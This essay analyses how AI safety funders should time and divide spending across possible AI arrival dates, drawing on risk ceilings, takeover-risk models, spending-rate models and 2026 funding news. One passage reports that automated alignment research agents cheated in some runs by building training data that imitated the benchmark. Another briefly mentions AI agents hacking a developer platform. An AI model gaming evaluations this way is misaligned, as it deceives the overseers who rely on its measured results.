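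Someone who wants to minimise the probability of existential catastrophe would wait far longer, but not forever, because waiting prolongs exposure to other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. She has to weigh this background risk against the one-off risk of launching AI. In an earlier model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. If that risk is 0.1% a year and a successful launch ends it, she should wait about 29 years in the same example, until the AI risk is down to 0.9%.

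The gap between eight months and 29 years comes from a disagreement about whose ruin counts. For an existing person who will otherwise die of old age, waiting is fatal, as it is for the gambler with the debt, but humanity can outlive its current members. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, and notes that his earlier paper found that very long delays could in theory be best if they reduced existential risk. He also says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could make things worse.

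Bostrom's argument weakens the case for delay but doesn't remove it. In the earlier comparison, takeover risk was 30% if AI arrived in the early period and 15% if it arrived in the middle one. If we assume that takeover would kill everyone and use Bostrom's life expectancies, existing people benefit from waiting for the lower risk if the wait is shorter than about eight years. Safety research that lowers the early risk without delaying AI doesn't require them to wait, so someone who accepts the person-affecting view has more reason to fund it than to campaign for a long pause.

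## Limits on catastrophe risk as a constraint

A funder who only minimises the probability of catastrophe would give up any other benefit for the smallest reduction in risk. She could instead set a limit on the probability, reject every plan that exceeds it, and choose among the remaining plans on other grounds. Insurers do the same when they cap their chance of insolvency and then try to make a profit.

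The economist A. D. Roy proposed an early rule of this family, "safety first", in 1952. His investor picks a return d that would be a disaster. If a portfolio's return has mean m and standard deviation s, then whatever the shape of its distribution,

P(return ≤ d) ≤ s²/(m − d)².

Roy's investor chooses the portfolio that makes this bound smallest. If a 20% loss would be a disaster, a portfolio with a mean return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% has at most a 16% chance of losing that much. For a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, the bound is 51%. An investor could instead use the bound as a constraint, for example by capping it at 20% and choosing the portfolio with the highest mean return among those that meet the cap.

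Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, add a cap to the Kelly criterion. The chance that their bettor's capital ever falls below a fraction α of its starting value must be less than β. That chance is hard to calculate, so they replace it with a condition on a single bet. If R is the factor by which one bet multiplies her capital, the cap is certain to hold when

E[R^(−λ)] ≤ 1, where λ = ln β / ln α.

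In the 60% game, suppose the gambler wants less than a 10% chance of ever losing half her money. Then λ is about 3.3, and the largest stake that meets the condition is 9.3% of her capital, slightly less than half-Kelly. If she would accept a 50% chance, the largest stake is exactly 20%, which is full Kelly, so the limit doesn't reduce her bet.

The cap only sets the Kelly fraction when there is a single kind of bet, but when there are many it can also change which bets the bettor makes. In a simulation with 19 risky bets and cash, Busseti and colleagues found that full Kelly had about a 40% chance of a 30% loss at some point, with growth of 6.2% a round. A 10% cap reduced the chance to 7% and growth to 4.3%. When they relaxed the condition until the chance was just under 10%, growth rose to 4.7%, compared with only about 3.5% for a fractional Kelly bettor with the same risk. In a second simulation,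 closer to ordinary investing, fractional Kelly did as well as the capped strategy.

A gambler can meet any such cap by keeping her money in cash. There may be no equally safe option for the world.

### A monthly ceiling on AI risk

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes a risk ceiling for AI companies. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the existential risk from each company's work, and the government would require the company to keep that risk below a level such as 1% a month. The ceiling limits the hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet.

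The 1% figure comes from an example in which AI, developed at full speed, takes 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything, with a 75% risk of an irreversible takeover. In the example, regulation cuts the risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. A 40% risk spread over three companies and 18 months is slightly under 1% per company per month.

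The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government could promise both to keep such a ceiling and not to delay AI by more than 12 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so a 12-month delay allows 30 months in total. Gan's ceiling is a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies.

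In his model, a lab divides a growing stock of computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard of every later model. Whether the lab can keep both promises depends on how quickly it can build this knowledge:

- Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
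- Reducing the hazard 57-fold takes about 5.8 halvings.
- If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months. (The rounded figures multiply to slightly less.)
- Since 17.2 is 0.57 of the 30 months available, research must be at least 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes.

Below that productivity, the lab can't keep both promises under any plan. Reaching it isn't enough either, because a lab that spent everything on safety would never build the final model. In Gan's plan, the lab spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows its original 18-month development path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so the same capability research takes 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and the rest can go to safety. With this plan, the lab keeps both promises if research is at least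 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't settle whether any plan works.

At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the original scenario. But customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the government could be sure that research was as productive as assumed, it could use a plan that starts with 7.5 months of safety research, and customers would lose only 4.1%.

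All of this rests on judgments. The 75% and 40% figures come from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan chose the research productivity that would make a 12-month pause at the start reduce 75% to 40%, which implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this way.

### When the safety work should happen

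Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), removes the limit on catastrophe risk and looks for the plan that reduces risk the most when a lab's customers will accept only a limited loss of service, set at about two months' worth over the 18 months. Among plans that take the extra computing power only from customers, the best he found doesn't delay any advance in capability. It gives safety more than a third of all computing power at first, then lowers the share in stages to the usual 5% by halfway through the rise in capability. This reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead, it falls to 14%.

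Safety research does more good early because its results protect against all the danger still to come. Customers also lose less when the lab takes computing power from them early, since the models they use are weaker and the lab has less computing power in total. But most of the improvement comes from doing more safety research, whenever it happens. A constant 14.8% share for safety research, with the same loss to customers, reduces the risk from 75% to 57.7%, and better timing lowers it by only about 6.7 points more.

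Early research could be the wrong choice if its results don't apply to later models. In the first paper, Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause devoted partly to safety. If half the knowledge goes out of date as AI advances and research becomes three times as productive, the best time to start is about nine months in. These assumptions favour waiting, but starting then cuts the risk by only three points more than starting at once (48 compared with 45).

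These models cover one lab's computing power during an 18-month period of very rapid progress, so they are only indirect evidence about how a funder should divide effort between arrival dates. "Early" here means early in that period, whether it begins in 2027 or 2040. One implication is that a funder could pay for outside safety research before the period begins. If that research halved the hazard, the lab would need 4.8 further halvings instead of 5.8. The minimum time would fall to about 14 months, and the required productivity would fall from 0.57 to 0.47. This helps only if the research is finished before AI arrives, so the funder still needs to estimate when that will be.

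### Ceilings on a funder's own plan

A funder could also apply a ceiling to each arrival period, refusing any plan that leaves too much risk in one of them. Suppose the 25/35/40 split leaves a 30% risk of catastrophe if AI arrives within 3 years, and each doubling of the effort on a period removes 5 points of risk if AI arrives then. To meet a ceiling, she takes effort from the two later periods in proportion:

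| Ceiling on early risk | Units for the early period | Change in overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25 | None |
| 25% | 50 | Up 0.9 points |
| 21% | 87 | Up 7.3 points |
| 19% | More than 100 | Not possible |

A ceiling on catastrophe risk in an early period can raise the overall probability of catastrophe, because it can increase the risk in later periods by more than it reduces the early risk. Each further percentage-point cut in the ceiling sacrifices more safety in later periods than the one before.

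A ceiling on the overall probability avoids this problem. It affects her choice only if she is also pursuing some other goal, since the 25/35/40 split already minimizes the overall probability. For instance, the 12-unit shift towards the middle period that follows from Taylor's estimates raises the overall risk by about 0.3 points. She could make the full shift only if the ceiling were at least that far above the minimum. Otherwise, she would have to stay closer to 25/35/40.

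### How much risk is tolerable?

Any ceiling needs a reason for its level. The AI Futures Project suggests the level that the United States could achieve by acting alone, adjusted if China also regulates. This shows what is feasible, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to the proposal, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the failure would be far worse.

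Gan also based his ceiling on what is feasible, setting it at the level that would use up exactly 12 months of delay if research were as productive as he assumes. The ceiling also does little to limit total risk. A hazard at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% risk, slightly more than the 75% from going at full speed. The risk in his main plan is only 8% because the hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time.

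Expected value offers another way to choose a level. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a planner deciding whether to build AI that will take over. If the AI is misaligned, everyone dies immediately. If it isn't, the economy grows by as much as 30% a year instead of 1.75%. Write W₀ for the value of the future without this AI and W₁ for its value with the AI if all goes well. Building it is worthwhile when (1 − p)W₁ is greater than W₀, so the highest tolerable risk is

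p = 1 − W₀/W₁.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, utility is logarithmic and has no upper limit. Above 1 it has an upper limit, so even unlimited wealth can add only a finite amount of utility. The middle column of the table gives the paper's results for 30% growth, with future value discounted at 3% a year.

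| Risk aversion | Tolerable risk | If people now consume 50 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

(The paper's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but its table and formula give 0.28%.)

The last column is a recalculation. Growiec and Prettner give life a value of zero at a bare subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply they assumed that people now consume about 47,000 times that level. With a coefficient of 1.5, this puts people today above 99% of the maximum possible utility, so AI could add almost nothing. If they consume 50 times the subsistence level instead, the tolerable risk is about 30 times as high. Growiec and Prettner think coefficients above 1 are the most realistic, and in both columns these give a much lower tolerable risk than logarithmic utility does. But a regulator couldn't defend a particular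 ceiling, such as 1%, with numbers that vary this much.

Like Bostrom's 97%, these figures compare building the AI now with never building it, and leave out the option of waiting for safety to improve. The tolerable risk is therefore the level above which building AI is worse than never building it. A planner who can reduce the risk further without giving up too much should still do so.

### Limits that fail or stop mattering

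Enforcing a ceiling can increase the risk of catastrophe if research is too unproductive. Gan simulates a lab that slows down whenever it would otherwise break the ceiling. At half the assumed productivity, the lab finishes 25 months late and the risk rises from 75% to about 82%, because it spends much longer operating dangerous models while learning little. When he assumes that full-speed progress takes 36 months instead of 18, the ceiling has almost no effect on the risk at this productivity. A government that adopts a ceiling therefore needs to decide in advance what to do if companies can't meet it.

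A ceiling also treats very similar risks very differently. Under a 5% limit, a plan with a 5.1% risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, while one with a 4.9% risk is acceptable, and reducing that risk to 1% earns no credit. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the plan that meets his ceiling with the smallest loss of services leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose 4.1% of five-year services. The plan that gives all spare computing power to safety leaves a 2% risk, and customers lose 13%. Both plans meet the ceiling, so a regulator who considered only the ceiling and the lost services would choose the first, accepting six more percentage points of catastrophe risk to save customers about 9% of their services.

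Setting a rate at which to trade benefits for lower risk avoids the sharp cut-off. Here the safer plan is better for anyone who would give up more than about 1.5% of those services to remove one percentage point of risk. The rate still needs a justification, but it applies at every level of risk and lets people compare a reduction in risk with what they would give up for it.

The case for a ceiling is stronger when the people taking the risk wouldn't bear most of the harm. An AI company keeps the profits from moving quickly while everyone shares the danger, so a government may not trust the company to weigh the risks against the benefits itself. A fixed limit would reward the company for using safer methods and for withdrawing a model that misbehaves. But the AI Futures Project warns that companies would press assessors to report low risks, that a hostile government could use the assessments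 to punish a company it disliked, and that monthly limits might not reward long-term safety research. A safety funder doesn't profit from the danger she is trying to reduce, so she has less need for a fixed limit and can compare risks and costs directly.

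## What to keep in reserve: money, people and credibility

Saving money is a bet that advanced AI will arrive later, so a safety funder also has to decide how quickly to spend. The field faces a similar choice about how quickly to use up researchers' working years and the public's trust, both of which are harder to replace than money.

### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model of this choice. A single funder controls all the money meant for AI safety. Each year she spends some of it on research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and the rest grows, at first by 20% a year and eventually by 8.5%. Research and influence combine into "preparedness", S. If AI arrives in a given year, the chance of success is

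1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

The chance of success follows an S-curve as preparedness increases, where S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance and l sets how steeply the curve rises. The funder looks for the spending plan with the highest chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates.

She can't just spend everything in the first year, because returns diminish quickly. Under the model's main settings, doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research. Influence also loses half its value in 2.8 years as AI companies rise and fall, while research loses about 3% of its value a year. The table gives the best average annual spending for 2022–2030 as a share of capital.

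| Chance of success if AI had come at once | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% | 35% | 8% | 5% |

(These are approximate, and the essay also gives the last figure as 6.5%.)

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the AI safety community was spending at most 3% of its money a year. The best plan did 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year in the middle row, where the median date for AI is 2030, but less than 2% better in the bottom row, where the median is 2050. The spending rate therefore matters most to people who expect AI soon.

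The higher rates also depend on holding the model's inputs fixed. When Cook later let nearly all of them vary at once, the best constant rate was only 4 to 6%, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook had thought about some of them for only five minutes.

Cook and Corlouer found few cases in which someone who expects AI soon should save in case it arrives later. In their example, the median arrival date is 2030, but the chance of success if AI arrived immediately is only 0.1%. A few years of spending would barely change that chance, while a few decades might bring the funder to the point where further spending raises it steeply. Saving is then the better choice if other catastrophes are unlikely in the meantime and influence either stays affordable or isn't essential.

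They also tried a warning period, in which the funder learns that AI is close and can still spend some of her savings. If she could spend 10% of her money over the last six months, she did 36% better than with no warning. With 20% over the last year, she did 56% better.

These two figures are shaky because the model raises spending to a different power before and after the warning, so the comparison depends on the unit of money. If spending is measured in millions of dollars, $100 million a year produces about 4.0 units of research in ordinary times and 1.3 during the warning, ignoring the help from earlier work. If it is measured in billions, the same spending produces 0.5 and 0.9. A warning is surely worth having, but we can't use the model to determine how much money to keep for it.

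Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model and gets lower rates. In the model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on research, without knowing how much is enough. If the median arrival date is ten years away, the funder should spend 5% a year in the first decade. If it is 2050, spending peaks at 3%, and if it is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for fifty years.

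Much of the gap comes from the value assigned to leftover money. In Cook and Corlouer's model, it is worthless once AI arrives. Dickens's funder can spend it on other good things if humanity survives, and she values it logarithmically, so like a Kelly bettor she never lets it run out. In an earlier draft of his model, where leftover money had no value, the optimal plan was to spend far more each decade, and in some conditions the whole budget at once.

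A funder who values having money left after survival may need to spend much less on surviving than one who cares only about survival. Suppose spending one unit gives a 30% chance of survival, and each doubling of spending adds 5 percentage points. A funder with 100 units who cares only about survival should spend them all. If she values survival at the logarithm of the units she has left, she should spend about 35.

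A fund that exists only for AI safety should therefore follow Cook and Corlouer on this point. Dickens's assumption better suits a foundation that funds several causes, although he points out that advanced AI might change the economy so much that money saved beforehand is nearly useless.

### Funding in 2026

Cook and Corlouer estimated that effective altruism's donors had $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion was Bankman-Fried's. His exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy 18 days after they published.

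Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, was on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). By rough public estimates, about $1 billion of that will go to AI safety, up from $400 million in 2025.

Much more money may come from Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The company has put shares into a charitable fund and matches shares that its employees pledge to charity. Together these commitments were worth $156 billion at the price on the first day of trading and about $144 billion three trading days after the sale, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Anthropic's seven cofounders have separately pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but they can revoke these pledges. Nobody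 knows how much of this will go to AI safety.

The donors can't spend the money yet either. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The cofounders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, much of the money will become available too late to build anything new with it.

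Even then, the field may not be able to use it well. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, modelled how much money could reach AI safety, narrowly defined. In his central scenario, funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can responsibly spend only $0.92 billion that year. About $20 billion is unspent by 2032, and the field can't use a full year's funding until 2033. This is one person's scenario, not a forecast. Its starting point of $0.22 billion for the whole field in 2025 is also well below the estimate for Coefficient Giving alone, so the real jump may be smaller.

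If he is roughly right, a small funder should spend now. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to what the field spends that year, a dollar spent in 2027 does nearly 17 times as much good as one spent in 2033, while six years of growth at 8.5% would only turn a dollar into $1.63. The case for saving is much stronger if the pledged money might never arrive. With an even chance of that, and spending then staying at $0.41 billion, a dollar saved until 2033 does 86% as much good on average as a dollar spent in 2027. This figure doesn't account for the chance that AI arrives before 2033.

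### Holding shares in AI companies

Many AI safety donors have much of their wealth in AI companies. TNW argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI now depends on these companies' valuations. One argument for keeping the shares is that they should be worth most if AI comes soon, when the danger is greatest. But Forethought expects that the AI safety community won't manage to spend most of its money in time if AI comes soon. If AI takes longer, a crash may wipe out much of the shares' value, or other companies may overtake today's leaders.

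Suppose a funder has 100 units to invest, and the values when AI arrives are:

| Arrival | AI shares | Diversified shares | Most she could spend well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 400 | 110 | 60 |
| 3 to 10 years | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Later | 50 | 200 | No limit |

These numbers are invented. With the running example's probabilities of 25%, 35% and 40%, the AI shares are worth 172.5 units on average and the diversified shares 160. But counting only what she could spend well, the AI shares provide 87.5 units and the diversified shares 147.5. The AI shares would be the better choice only if she could spend at least 350 units well in the early case.

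She could raise that limit of 60 by selling some shares now to pay for the hiring and training that let projects grow quickly later. A donor who can't sell yet could still decide which projects to fund, so that the money can go out as soon as it's available.

### What later money could buy

Money might buy more safety research later because AI systems will do some of the work, and they have already started. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to reduce ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents proposed training methods, tested them against benchmarks and tried again. Their best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers had proposed any. Anthropic reported that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of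 the gap to a perfect score, while the human ideas closed 20%.

The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of runs, for example by making training data that imitated the benchmark. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the computing power for training models, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. An earlier Anthropic study that included training put the cost at $22 an hour.

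Those agents could measure their success against benchmarks. Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

Agents save less money on a whole project than on its experiments, because people still have to supply the judgement. A project that needs 80 hours of experiments and 20 hours of judgement, all at $150 an hour, costs $15,000. If agents do the experiments at $22 an hour, the project costs $4,760. That is about a third of the original price, although the experiments cost only about a seventh as much as before. The more experiments the agents run, the more the field needs people who can tell which ones are worthwhile.

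Whether to wait for cheaper work depends on how soon AI might arrive. Let h be the chance that it arrives in the next year, and suppose a dollar saved for a year buys g times as much work as a dollar spent now. If work done now loses a fraction d of its value over the year, saving the dollar is better when

(1 − h)g > h + (1 − h)(1 − d).

In the running example, a 25% chance over three years is about 9% a year. With Cook and Corlouer's rates of decay, g must be above 1.07 for research and only 0.88 for influence. A funder who earns 8.5% on her investments should be nearly indifferent about when to buy research, and should buy influence later unless competition drives up its price. But for someone who sees a 50% chance of arrival within the year, the thresholds are 1.97 and 1.78, and she should buy both now. (This compares single dollars. Because returns to a year's spending diminish, she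 will usually want to spend something every year.)

Lower prices raise g only if they are still to come. If agents can already do a piece of work cheaply, she has no reason to delay it.

### Working lives

A funder can save a researcher's salary for later, but not the researcher's time. People are still a reserve in the sense that their skills grow and they can train others.

Cook and Corlouer's essay includes a second model for this. In this model, the field has a stock of skills, people, knowledge and trust, which it can "crunch" into immediately useful work that loses about 40% of its value within a year. The field should crunch no more than about 3% of the stock a year if the median arrival date is 2040 or 2050, and 5 to 10% if it is 2030. These rates would be higher if the essay's forecasts gave more weight to arrival within a few years.

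An individual who crunches may burn out. Suppose a researcher working at a steady pace does one unit of work a year and has a 5% chance of leaving the field each year. If she pushes herself, she does 1.3 units a year but has a 25% chance of leaving. On average, the hard pace produces slightly more work over three years (3.0 units compared with 2.9) but much less over ten (4.9 compared with 8.0). These numbers are made up, but a pace that makes sense if AI arrives in 2027 can easily deprive the field of a third of someone's career if it arrives in the late 2030s.

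Students face a similar choice when deciding whether to leave a course early. Suppose a student with three years left could do one unit of work a year if she left now, or two a year after finishing. Leaving produces more work if AI arrives within six years. If the late period means arrival in 20 years and the other arrivals are spread evenly, finishing gives her about 50% more work on average. But early work is more neglected, and weighting each unit by the earlier figures for other people's effort (100, 400 and 2,000 units) makes the two choices almost equal. So a student should probably leave if she would learn little in those three years and stay if she would learn a lot.

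### Credibility

Ord's worry about a loss of credibility in 2027 already had some basis when he wrote. In December 2025, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* complained that "AI 2027, which was actually AI 2028, is now AI 2029", and compared such delays to Elon Musk's repeated promises of self-driving cars. Progress in 2026 made much of what the post said about the limits of AI out of date. But even a commenter who argued that a 10% chance of early arrival was enough to justify the field's priorities expected some loss of credibility.

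A year that passes without the event is weaker evidence against a forecast than such critics suggest, provided that the forecaster gave a probability. In March, Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance of arrival by 2028. If another forecaster gave 5% and 2028 ends without the event, someone who had trusted both equally should favour the second by about 57 to 43. But a person who remembers only that Kokotajlo's group "predicted 2027" will think the forecast has failed completely. Ord writes in his essay for Forethought that most people treat a named year as the moment they are allowed to start complaining.

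Giving a range has little downside for the forecaster and protects other people's credibility as well as her own. She can still warn that AI may arrive early. Trust that nobody uses before AI arrives is wasted, like unspent money, and an early warning that proves right can add to it. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that its early bets on AI safety, which many people found weird at the time, now look "quite prescient". Cook and Corlouer expect trust to be especially valuable in a warning period, when panicked people may look for someone to follow. Advocates could then also take risks with their reputations that would be foolish earlier.

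### Work that can't wait

The harm from postponing long-timeline work depends on the kind of work. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, argues that detailed research on a distant danger is often better left for later. Early research may address the wrong risk or the wrong part of it, or other people might have done it anyway. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness, and thought it plausible that it made such research worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

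Other work is worth more the earlier it happens. Ord's examples are choosing a direction before much effort has gone the wrong way, building skills, and recruiting people who then recruit others. Some research also has to go through many stages in order, and adding people at the end doesn't make up for starting late, though he was least sure about this. He thought early work on direction or growth (skills and recruitment) might be worth ten times as much as later work.

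Ord was writing when the median expert expected human-level AI in about 2040, so his advice to put growth before research for a decade doesn't carry over to 2026. His distinction between growth and research still helps a funder decide what to protect during a push on short timelines. She would lose little, and may gain, by postponing most detailed research on the AI of 2045, but she would lose more by postponing training and field-building.

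Suppose the field grows by 20% a year but stops growing for three years while everyone prepares for early arrival. It will be 42% smaller at every later date than it would have been. If each doubling adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success, the pause lowers that chance by 3.9 points if AI arrives after those three years, or by 3.0 points on average in the running example. Doubling the effort on early arrival raises it by only 1.25 points on average.

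A push on short timelines wouldn't stop growth altogether. One reader replied to Ord in 2014 that a movement has to be built around something, and that it must do interesting research, not only talk about it, to attract researchers rather than talkers. The reader also thought that people learn things from trying concrete problems that they can't learn from planning. Ord had already accepted that some early research was needed for such reasons. The estimated loss from the pause is therefore an upper limit, but short-timeline work can avoid most of that loss only by bringing in and training new people.

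Redwood Research, a safety organisation that Coefficient Giving helped to start, is a recent example of capacity built before it was urgently needed. When AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach. A funder who had waited until the hack to start such a group would not have had one ready to help.

### Reviewing the split each year

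Reviewing a proportional split is useful only if the funder has learned something new, and there was a lot of news in 2026. In March, Kokotajlo forecast a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Suppose a funder split her 100 units this way, and that by November the right figure for the current term was 60%, with the other chances shrinking in proportion. Keeping the March split would waste the equivalent of 20 units. If she switched fully to the November split and the March forecast was right, she would waste 19. Moving halfway, to 44 units for the current term, would waste about 5 in either case.

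How much she gains from a review depends on how much she has already committed. Suppose the two forecasts compared earlier, 50/30/20 and 10/30/60, are equally likely to be right, and she will learn which one is. Until then she spends according to their average, and afterwards she divides what is left as well as she can.

| Units committed before the news | Wasted if 50/30/20 is right | Wasted if 10/30/60 is right |
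|---|---|---|
| 33 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 67 | 1 | 4 |
| 90 | 6 | 9 |
| 100 (a fixed split) | 11 | 12 |

She can avoid most of the waste of a fixed split by keeping only a third of her units uncommitted. General-purpose staff and money make this easier because she can move them without starting again.

Real news is less reliable than this. If it points to the right forecast only three times in four, a review is worth about 3 units on average, and moving people between projects could easily cost more than that. Holding money back specially for the review also has a cost. If AI has a 9% chance of arriving before the news, keeping back a third of the units she would otherwise have used costs the equivalent of nearly 4 units. That is worthwhile for news that will settle the matter, but not for another survey that is right three times in four. Money she planned to spend later anyway costs her nothing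 to keep uncommitted, so she can review that part of the plan every year.
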